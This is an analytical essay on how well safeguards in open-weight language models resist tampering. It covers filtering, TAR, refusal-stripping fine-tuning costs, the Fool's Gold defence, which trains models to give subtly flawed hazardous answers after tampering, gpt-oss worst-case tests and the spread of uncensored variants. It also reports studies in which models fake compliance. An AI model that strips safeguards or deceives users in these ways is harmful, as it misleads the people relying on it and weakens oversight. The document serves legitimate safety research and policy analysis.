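Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Detailed facts about a pathogen come from a small share of documents, so a model trained without them doesn't learn the facts. But a model needs no special documents to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. When O'Brien's team tested a smaller model that others had trained without toxic text, it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart. The details of the filter may matter even for technical knowledge, since Casper and colleagues report that the filtering tried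 on gpt-oss was ineffective.

### Earlier defences and outside tests

Before this, most researchers had tried to protect models after the main training was over. The best-known attempt was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which appeared in 2024. Its developers trained the model further against simulated attacks so that it would withstand them. Their first draft claimed resistance to thousands of attack steps. The published paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claims resistance to hundreds and says that the model kept its harmless abilities.

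*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presents several case studies of defences against tampering and warns against relying on them too much. According to O'Brien's team, that paper and another independent evaluation found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable. The team left TAR out of its own comparison, partly because it needs so much computing power.

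In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, searching for the most damaging settings each time. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help), and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Under its most damaging attack, every model scored above 0.74 for harm. The published TAR model's highest harm score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without TAR. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on the general test, against 45 per cent for the original. When Hossain's team applied TAR to three models themselves, the average harm score after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 for one model and did not improve for the other two.

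TAR therefore made tampering slightly harder and made the model worse for everyone, including honest users. A company competing for users would have the same reason to drop TAR that Stability AI had to loosen its filter.

*TamperBench* covers safeguards that work by refusing requests, so its results provide little evidence about filtering. Defences against fine-tuning can also push attackers towards tampering that takes fewer resources, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that such safeguards remain brittle against it.

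### Handing the model the missing text

An attacker may not need to alter a filtered model if they can supply the missing information themselves. O'Brien's team had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked their own models the questions with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but almost as well as the unfiltered one when they had it. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

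How much supplying text to a model helps an attacker depends on the text. The researchers point out that an attacker doesn't need a model to read text that is easy to find and follow. A model that can explain the text is more useful when it is hard to follow. The attacker also has to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that experts search the web better than novices do, and suspect that the same holds for models, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may be poor at finding the right papers. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. In the choice model, supplying text is a route with almost no tampering cost, but a model that relies on supplied text is probably worth less to the attacker than one that already knows the subject.

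### What the attack cost

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $3 to $6 an hour, the attack costs about $100 to $200. That is somewhat more than the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues suggest for attacks of thousands of steps, but the difference is too small to matter to any of the four tiers.

Counting steps makes the defence look stronger than it is. A model that withstands 10,000 steps instead of 100 is a hundred times as resistant by that measure, but the attacker's computing bill rises only from about $2 to $200. As O'Brien's team say, anyone who can run the first hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

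O'Brien's team think good data may be harder to get. The organisers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, which also cover other subjects. The team infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, in which case computing would be a minor part of the bill. They admit that nobody knows how good the data has to be. Once somebody has collected the data, copying it costs nothing.

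### Keeping the cost above $10,000 for three years

A small group might have about $10,000 for a whole project, so a developer might want tampering to cost more than that for at least three years after release. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cost on the day of release must be at least

$10,000 × *r*³

The computing power a dollar buys has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Better training methods may also have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three a year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

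| Yearly fall in the cost of tampering | Cost needed at release | Compared with a $200 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (better chips only) | $27,000 | 140 times |
| 2 times (better chips, some better methods) | $80,000 | 400 times |
| 4.2 times (better chips, all better methods) | $740,000 | 3,700 times |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the threefold gain applies to training a new model. Some of that gain comes from faster software and better ways of adjusting weights, which would also help someone fine-tuning an old model. The rest comes from better model designs and initial training data, which an attacker starting from weights released three years ago can't change. The middle row is a guess at how much of the gain carries over to an old model. The cost of data could fall faster than the cost of computing, since AI models can now do some of the sorting. O'Brien's team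 used one to label about 75,000 documents for their filter.

Better training methods help attackers more by making it cheaper to build an unfiltered model from scratch. One of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 chip-hours to train, or $47,000 to $94,000 at the same prices. No attacker would pay more than that to undo a safeguard in it, so a tampering cost of $740,000 would be pointless in a model of this size. If training costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, the $94,000 would fall to about $1,300 in three years. No safeguard in a model this small could then keep an attacker's costs above $10,000.

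Larger models cost far more to train, which leaves more room for a safeguard. Each step of fine-tuning also costs more, roughly in proportion to the model's size. If the $200 attack took the same number of steps on a model with 700 billion parameters, it would cost about $20,000. That is less than the $27,000 needed if only chips improve, and the attack may take fewer steps, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. In a preliminary test by Hossain's team, a model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 for harmful help after tampering, against 0.83 for its 8-billion version. That test concerned refusals, so it is only weak evidence about filtered knowledge.

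### What a novice gets done in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of how much AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters.

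Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures and had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages.

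These results give a rough idea of how much AI help improves a novice's chances of success. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks was that it multiplied the success rate by 1.32. The internet group's success rate was 6.6 per cent, so this means about two extra successes per hundred novices. At the top of the plausible range, a factor of 2.35, it means about nine.

Each participant had 156 hours (39 sessions of four hours) in a laboratory that someone else had paid for and equipped, and more than nine in ten still failed. A real attacker would have to find premises, buy materials without attracting attention and then do more than the trial required. Compared with this, renting two chips for 17 hours is a trivial expense. By the cost-share rule, a $200 item would hardly ever decide whether such a project goes ahead, though it might decide which model the attackers use.

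Hong's participants were students who weren't motivated by a cause, and a determined group might choose its members better and work for longer. Companies have also released stronger models since mid-2025. These could help considerably more, but we can't tell how much more from a trial of older models.

### Which attackers a filter would affect

Casual users are the easiest to deter, but stopping them matters least because few will enter a laboratory. Someone merely curious about pathogens will get poor answers from a filtered model and can then try another. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the number of uncensored model variants on Hugging Face at about 7,000. Organised criminals could afford $10,000, but few would see a profit in a biological weapon.

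State programmes have their own biologists and data. Even the $740,000 in the table would be a small part of a budget of millions, and a state that didn't want to pay it could train a model on any text it chose.

That leaves committed individuals and small groups, and among them the filter matters most to those who lack biological knowledge. To undo it, they would need to gather the right papers and then judge whether the retrained model's answers were correct. Trained biologists are best able to do both, but they need the model least. An extremist cell with plenty of biological knowledge, like the one in Zhang's example, could probably undo the filter if it had someone with the computing skills. It would gain less from doing so than a cell without that knowledge, which might not manage it. Most real groups would fall between these two, with a member who knows one part of the work and needs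 help with another.

### Why a low barrier could be enough

Anyone who downloads an uncensored variant of an ordinary open model can access whatever knowledge the model contains. Removing the refusals from a filtered model does not restore the missing biological knowledge, and neither did fine-tuning it on unrelated text in O'Brien's tests. Someone would have to deliberately train the model on the missing biology.

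Hobbyists put years of work into sexual image models because many people wanted the pictures. Far fewer people want a chatbot that knows more about dangerous pathogens, and anyone who made one for an attack would have good reason not to post it under a public account. Even if undoing a filter costs only $200, filtering might cut off the supply of ready-made models with the knowledge restored. A small group would have to restore it themselves, which takes far more skill than running a copy.

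A group that repaired a model badly could end up worse off. Even the intact models in Hong's trial often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A novice using a half-repaired model would probably get more of these errors and have no easy way to spot them.

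Delay can help too. If a group needs three months to find someone who can fine-tune a model, its members have three more months in which they might fall out, run short of money or attract police attention, and the new recruit might report them. Filtering adds little to the cost of training a new model, so it would be worthwhile even if it stopped only a few groups.

### Why it might change nothing

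Filtering has no effect on anyone who can use an equally good unfiltered model. O'Brien's team say that the models they released are less capable than other open models of the same size, so an attacker loses nothing by using another model instead. Their experiment shows what filtering could do in a model that people had reason to prefer.

A low tampering cost also protects least when AI help is most valuable. If AI improves a novice's chances as little as Hong's trial suggests, keeping it from novices prevents little harm. If newer models help much more, groups will have more reason to pay for tampering. A cost of $200 mainly stops people who value the help at less than $200, and they are unlikely to be the ones building a biological weapon. A cost of $27,000 could be more than a small group has, however much it wants the help.

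On present evidence, reducing the number of ready-made copies is a better reason to filter than raising the cost of fine-tuning. For that to work, a filter has to be in place before an open model becomes good enough to make a large difference in the laboratory. Otherwise people can keep using the unfiltered model, as many did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

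## Fool's Gold and models that answer wrongly once tampered with

Someone who pays to restore filtered knowledge gets a working model. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that leaves tampering as cheap as before but makes the resulting model unreliable. The defended model refuses dangerous requests as usual. If someone strips out its refusals, it answers fluently and confidently, but many of its answers contain an error that makes them useless, and nothing in the text shows which ones are wrong.

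The idea comes from computer security, where defenders plant fake machines, files or passwords to mislead intruders. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, put the deception inside the model's weights because an attacker can discard anything outside them.

### Training a model to mislead after tampering

Russinovich trained each model in two states. In one, the training software simulated an attack that removes refusals, and he rewarded convincing answers that contained a critical error. In the other, the model was intact, and he trained it to keep refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary questions as before. The altered model wrote the false answers by changing one important detail in a real answer, which kept the style the same. In a second stage, he collected new answers from the altered model and trained it to prefer the wrong ones to the usable ones.

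An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows why he had to simulate the attack during training. When he trained Qwen3-14B to produce the phrase under simulated attack, its chance of doing so was 0.55 per cent while the model was intact and 99.98 per cent after a real attack. With ordinary training, the chance fell from 78 per cent before the attack to 0.14 per cent afterwards. The attack might therefore have removed false answers taught in the ordinary way along with the refusals.

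### How often the answers were wrong

Russinovich tested the defence on eight models from five families, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. He removed the refusals from each defended model with a newly prepared attack, then asked it questions that had not been used in its training. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked three to seven critical elements of each answer and graded the answer by the weakest. An answer had a fatal flaw if its procedure would fail as written for a reason that a layperson would not notice. Models without the defence also make such mistakes, so he measured how often they did.

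| Model | Fatally flawed answers, no defence | Fatally flawed answers, with defence | Prompts with a fully usable answer after repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | No valid measure |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% | 37.5% (uncertain) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% | No valid measure |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% | No valid measure |
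| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% | Not counted, failed the main test |

Seven models passed the preset tests, which required at least 40 per cent of answers to be fatally flawed. Between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers were flawed, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. The gain was smallest for gpt-oss-20b, because its altered version was already wrong nearly half the time without the defence. The intact models refused almost exactly as often as before, and their scores on a mathematics test fell by at most about one point.

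These gains are probably too large. An expert in such weapons checked the answers without knowing GPT-4.1's verdicts. The expert confirmed 86 per cent of the fatal flaws GPT-4.1 had found, but also found flaws in many answers it had passed, including answers from undefended models. Correcting for this cuts the gains roughly in half, to about 14 to 42 points. The audit relied on this one expert, who could not decide on 39 of the 140 answers.

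### What an attacker can still get

An attacker can ask the same question many times. With 64 answers to each question, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure on two of 24 test prompts for Qwen3-14B and on 15 of 24 for Qwen3.5-27B. About half of Qwen3.5-27B's individual answers were flawed, but the defence still gave that model little protection against a patient attacker. With so few prompts, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the two models is large.

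The defence also does nothing if someone gets the intact model to answer by wording a request cleverly. On the defended Qwen3-14B, about 19 per cent of the answers obtained this way were flawed, roughly the same share as for the original model. Attackers can do this on their own computers, with no provider watching, so it may be the closest alternative to tampering. A developer who used Fool's Gold would therefore still need refusals that withstand such requests.

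Russinovich limits his main claim to attackers who have no other source of correct hazardous information, and he found that outside information could undo much of the defence's effect. The defence also fails if an undefended copy of the same model is already public, because attackers can use that instead. It can therefore protect only new models that have it from their first release, and as of the paper nobody had released one.

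### Lowering the value instead of raising the price

In the choice model, filtering raises the cost of tampering, *C*. Fool's Gold leaves *C* alone and makes the value of the tampered model, *V*, smaller and less certain. If *q* is the chance that an answer is right and *L* is what the attacker loses by acting on a wrong one, then

expected value of acting on an answer = *q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *L*

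Suppose a correct procedure is worth $50,000 to the attacker and a failed attempt wastes $20,000 of materials and time. These sums are invented, and the calculation overstates the attacker's returns by counting every answer without a judged fatal flaw as correct. Acting on an answer from the undefended Qwen3-14B is worth about $37,000 on average, while acting on one from the defended version loses about $13,000. For Qwen3.5-27B, the defence reduces the average value from about $40,900 to $14,400, so an attacker with no better option would still go ahead. Acting on an unchecked answer stops being worthwhile once more than about 71 per cent of answers are wrong.

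The result depends heavily on *L*. A criminal who asks for malicious code can often run it within seconds and ask again if it fails, so a wrong answer sets them back very little. A failed attempt in a laboratory may waste weeks. Errors also add up over a long project. If a plan needs five correct answers in a row and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all from Qwen3.5-27B falls from about 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. The defence does little against requests with no technical details to get wrong. When Russinovich tested requests for persuasive writing, the share of flawed answers hardly changed.

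An attacker with enough money can overcome a high tampering cost, but dealing with false answers takes knowledge. One person can also pay for the tampering on behalf of thousands, but everyone who uses a copy of the altered model still gets its false answers.

An attacker who sees the price of tampering rise can switch to another route, so they lose at most the advantage that tampering had over the next-best alternative. An attacker who doesn't notice that the tampered model's answers are wrong has no reason to switch, and can lose much more. Defences that visibly break the model don't have this effect. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes "self-destruction" defences, which aim to leave the attacker with a less capable model, but the attacker will probably notice that the model has become incompetent and download another.

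### A novice, an expert and a downloader

A novice can't check the answers, and their appearance is little help. An automatic grader that scores how useful an answer looks gave the defended and undefended altered models similar marks in most tests. A novice who knows about the defence will look for another model or give up. One who doesn't may well blame themselves when the procedure fails, as some professionals have. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes three expert testers who attacked a computer network without knowing that 19 per cent of its machines were decoys. They aimed 83 per cent of their attacks at the decoys, and when those attacks failed they suspected their own typing or their tools.

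An expert can check the model's answers, but this takes time and skill. In Russinovich's tests, an attacker able to verify every critical detail obtained a fully correct procedure from the defended Qwen3-14B on 42 per cent of prompts. One able to verify half of the details did so on 16 per cent. A fifth of the details never appeared correctly in any of the 64 answers, so the attacker would have to know them already. For an expert, the defence works much like making tampering harder, except that the extra work comes with each answer instead of once. The small groups with one partly trained member fall between novices and experts, and some will miss an error that matters.

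Raising the cost of tampering does the least to deter people who download someone else's uncensored variant, but they are the most exposed to false answers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. People who make these variants usually check whether the model still refuses. A defended model would pass because it answers, though wrongly, so its maker could upload it in good faith. Users who know the subject might spot the errors and warn others, but few people with expert knowledge of weapons are likely to post reviews.

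### Whether doubt would spread to other models

Like hidden LoJack units, Fool's Gold could protect models that don't have it, if attackers suspect that those models have it too. Suppose an attacker doesn't know whether Qwen3-14B has the defence and could instead use an older model worth $30,000. With the invented sums above, they should switch to the older model if they think the chance that Qwen3-14B is defended is more than about 14 per cent.

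Attackers know roughly when a model came out, so they don't need to worry about wrong answers from this technique in a model released years before the technique existed. Russinovich says that a developer would need to warn users in the model's documentation, which would also tell attackers which models to avoid.

Ferguson-Walter's testers show that a warning alone can create suspicion. In a later round, the researchers told them that the network contained decoys when it had none. The testers spent a lot of time looking for decoys, confidently identified some real machines as fake and never concluded that there were no decoys. But real decoys had fooled the same three people earlier, and they had no other network to attack.

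*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed a larger experiment with 123 professional testers in four groups, with or without decoys and with or without a warning. Real decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect. This is encouraging for a developer who has to disclose the defence, though an attacker warned about an AI model can change models much more easily than an intruder can change networks.

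Attackers already have some reason to distrust undefended models. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying and pretending to comply. Many pretended, and the researchers found no apparent cause. The fake answers fooled every automatic grader tested that looked only at the answers.

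Doubt is most likely to spread among uncensored variants, because people who download them rarely know what a stranger did to the model. In one of Russinovich's tests, further training an undefended model on false answers raised its share of fatally flawed answers from 20 to 84 per cent. A variant can therefore be unreliable even if the original developer added no defence. But if attackers start to trust only variants from well-known makers, those makers gain customers and the doubt has less effect.

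### Teaching a model false facts

Fool's Gold leaves the correct knowledge in the model and changes what the model writes after tampering. Developers could instead try to teach the model false facts, so that tampering uncovers nothing true. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in addition to their filtering, training models on documents with incorrect information about biological threats. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material when attacked, but the false documents often raised their scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models guess the answers, and that documents falsified one at a time did not give the models a coherent false belief.

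Later work suggests that better documents could do more. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that training on synthetic documents can change what a model treats as true, even when a notice at the top labels the document as false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to use one round of training for many facts instead of a separate round for each. It proposes the method for auditing models and for building test models with known flaws. Nobody has yet shown that such beliefs would survive an attacker's further training. False facts would also mislead people who use the model without tampering, whereas Fool's Gold is meant to take effect only after someone removes the refusals.

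### Honest users and people who act on the answers

Honest people alter models too. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models refused as many as 98.2 per cent of legitimate military questions. According to Michigan Public, security researchers use models without refusals, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. If any of these users downloaded an altered version of a defended model, they could plan around false information.

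Safety testers would also have trouble. Casper and colleagues argue that testers need to tamper with open models to find out what an attacker could get from them, but a tester who counts answers without checking the facts would overstate the danger of a defended model. Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers from one weapons benchmark, and none of their scores fell.

Panfilov and colleagues advise against encouraging models to deceive even malicious users, because the deception may leak into other subjects and give providers a false sense of security. Russinovich found some leakage. The defence, trained only on chemical and biological hazards, also corrupted answers to other harmful requests, which is arguably useful. But the untampered gpt-oss-20b also gave specific wrong values for ordinary laboratory protocols about five percentage points more often than it did before the defence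 was added, so a student who had never tampered with the model could get a wrong value.

A wrong answer can still be dangerous. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9 per cent of those from defended models could have made the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3 per cent of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. An accident would almost certainly do less harm than the successful release of a pathogen, but a fire in a block of flats could do more harm than the drugs someone was making there. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting the defence to the few subjects where an attacker's success would be catastrophic, but it would first have to stop the false answers from spreading to other subjects.

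## The release of gpt-oss and the comparison with existing open models

A defence like Fool's Gold achieves little if attackers can already get an equally capable model without the defence. In August 2025 OpenAI applied similar reasoning to the release of gpt-oss-120b. Before publishing the weights, its researchers trained a private copy to be as dangerous as they could make it and compared it with models already available. They concluded that the release would give attackers little they did not already have. Other people have since shared hundreds of versions with the refusals removed.

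### Risk beyond what already exists

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to open models when researchers disagreed about whether publishing weights was dangerous. They thought much of the disagreement came from incomplete comparisons. For example, a chatbot that gives information about a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information.

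"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out a six-step framework: name the threat and who is behind it, estimate how much of the harm happens anyway, describe existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the harm, judge how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. It found that six of the seven earlier studies it checked were incomplete. In its own trial of the method, it rated the marginal risk as low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. It rated the marginal risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. It predicted that people would keep using already released models to make these images even if later ones had robust safeguards, and many users did stay with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

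Kapoor and his co-authors did not offer the framework as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the risks of openness against the benefits, and it cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

Marginal risk has since entered official advice and company policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as one way for policymakers to approach open releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) would base the amount of testing a model gets on its marginal risk, with the most testing for an open model that beats the best closed ones. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models.

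DeepSeek published its own version on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company gives each new model a level in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
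| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that the company asked before the release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, OpenAI defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

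In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained one copy further in biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges of the kind used in student competitions.

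The researchers compared the results with those of three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also included OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker might get from it through clever prompting.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
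|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how for making biological weapons | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing faults in protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |
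| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on the test of unwritten know-how, so the two models were about equal in both accounts. Even the fine-tuned model was worse than the human experts at finding errors in protocols.

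Training the model on hacking barely improved its performance. The gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and none of the other methods tried added more than four points. Wallace and his co-authors estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker might manage that many when searching software for flaws on their own machines, but so many failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

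In biology, most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. An attacker could therefore probably get much of it for far less than a million dollars. OpenAI had cut some biology datasets by about half before training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace's team acknowledged that the release might slightly increase biological capability, and said their findings had contributed to the decision to release the model.

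### What an equal alternative does to a safeguard

OpenAI was in effect estimating the gap from the choice model, which is the difference between what an attacker gains from one route and from the next-best one. Suppose help from an altered gpt-oss is worth $10,500 to an attacker, help from an altered R1-0528 is worth $10,000, and both cost the same to obtain. Publishing gpt-oss adds $500 to what the attacker can gain. A perfect safeguard in gpt-oss would remove only that $500, because the attacker could use R1-0528 instead. So when a new model is no better than what is already public, neither releasing it nor hardening it changes the harm much.

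This conclusion depends on the alternatives really being equal. Wallace's team compared test scores but not how easy each model is to run and alter, which affects an attacker's costs. They also fine-tuned only their own model, so the rival models could probably do more harm than their scores suggest, and the lead of gpt-oss is probably smaller. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because an attacker who fears detection might prefer gpt-oss, which can be run privately, despite its lower scores.

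Averages can also hide an important difference in a single skill. The fine-tuned model was clearly better than other open models at diagnosing faults in protocols that are not online. If novices in a laboratory fail mostly because they cannot work out what went wrong, a lead on that test may matter more than a tie on the others. The margins of error on some tests were also several points wide, enough to hide a small real increase.

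### When each release raises the baseline

Wallace and his co-authors acknowledged that, under their method, a series of open releases could gradually reach High capability even if no single model was much better than the last. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on some dangerous skill, and developers publish anything that beats the current best by no more than three points. Ten releases later the best score could be 60, although every model passed the test. Two companies could take turns, each using the other's latest model as the baseline. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's comparison because its baseline shifts and no outside body supervised it.

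One reply is to add a fixed ceiling. OpenAI's first question was whether the model could reach High, and the answer does not depend on what rivals publish. If the ceiling in the example were 50, the company would have to hold back the seventh release, which would score 51. But a ceiling binds only the developers who adopt it, and they choose its level. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it bases its limits mainly on expert judgement.

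Another reply is that a developer achieves nothing by withholding a model if someone else publishes an equal one. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's decision, but every developer in a series of similar releases can make the same argument, and the total risk still rises. The argument also fails for a developer with a clear lead, since nobody else is about to publish an equal model.

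Defences may improve as well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face's staff investigated with open models because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work. For Tse's team, the acceptable level of capability depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm. If defences keep pace, small increases in capability need not add up to more damage. That seems more plausible for software, which its makers can patch within days, than for biology, where a vaccine takes much longer.

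The increases are not always small. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026, and Anthropic tested its hacking ability that September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks on Google Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, produced 56. On another test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos 6 per cent, while the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but the US government's testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 as very capable at hacking for an open model.

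A comparison with other open models would have shown that GLM-5.3 greatly increased risk. Now that anyone can download it, the next open model with the same ability adds almost no risk. A rule based only on marginal risk is therefore stricter with the first developer to reach a dangerous level than with those who follow.

### One person tampers and thousands download

Most people who use altered models never alter one themselves. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. They found 3,471 such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 people or groups made the 3,471 models, and 61 per cent of these makers published only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated,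 with three accounts producing 52 per cent of the copies.

Removing an original model therefore has little effect. One of the three big repackaging accounts, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remain elsewhere. Acting early against a few repackagers would probably do more than pursuing a thousand producers. The counts are approximate because an AI model did the classifying and nobody checked a sample by hand.

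Garcia's team also found that producers published about 89 originals a month before a tool released in late 2025 automated tampering, and about 338 a month afterwards. The supply of new base models was also changing, so the tool may not explain the whole rise. Still, a rise this large when tampering got easier suggests that making it harder would reduce the number of originals.

Whether users would notice is less certain, because one good copy can serve everyone. The number of applications built on these models began to rise in mid-2025, before the automated tool came out, while a popular download service was making the models easier to install. Users seem to depend more on how convenient the copies are than on how many originals exist.

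The cost of tampering with a large model is known for GLM-5.3. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to weaken its refusals. The altered model refused only 2 to 12 per cent of harmful requests on three standard tests, and its science scores did not fall. If one person spends *F* on tampering and *N* people use the result, the cost per user is

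*F* ÷ *N*

Split among 10,000 users, a tampering cost of $4,400 comes to 44 cents each. If a better safeguard made tampering a hundred times as expensive, it would cost $440,000, or $44 each. No casual user would pay $440,000 alone, but some would pay $44.

Usually downloaders pay nothing, because whoever did the work gives it away. The cost of tampering then matters to them only if it stops everyone capable from publishing a copy. If each of *n* capable people has a chance *p* of paying the cost and sharing the result, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

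1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 1,000 capable people, which is close to the number of producers that Garcia's team found, this gives:

| Chance that any one person pays and publishes | Chance that a copy appears |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

A safeguard that deters 99 per cent of capable hobbyists would do almost nothing to keep a tampered copy from everyone else, while one that deters 99.99 per cent would usually keep such a copy from appearing. A few enthusiasts are bound to pay $4,400 to tamper with a model. A hobbyist almost certainly would not pay $440,000, but a company might. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, paid for an uncensored version of a model from the French developer Mistral and sells access to an uncensored model at 20 cents per million tokens. At that price, a seller would have to process 2.2 trillion tokens to take in $440,000,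 before paying for the computers.

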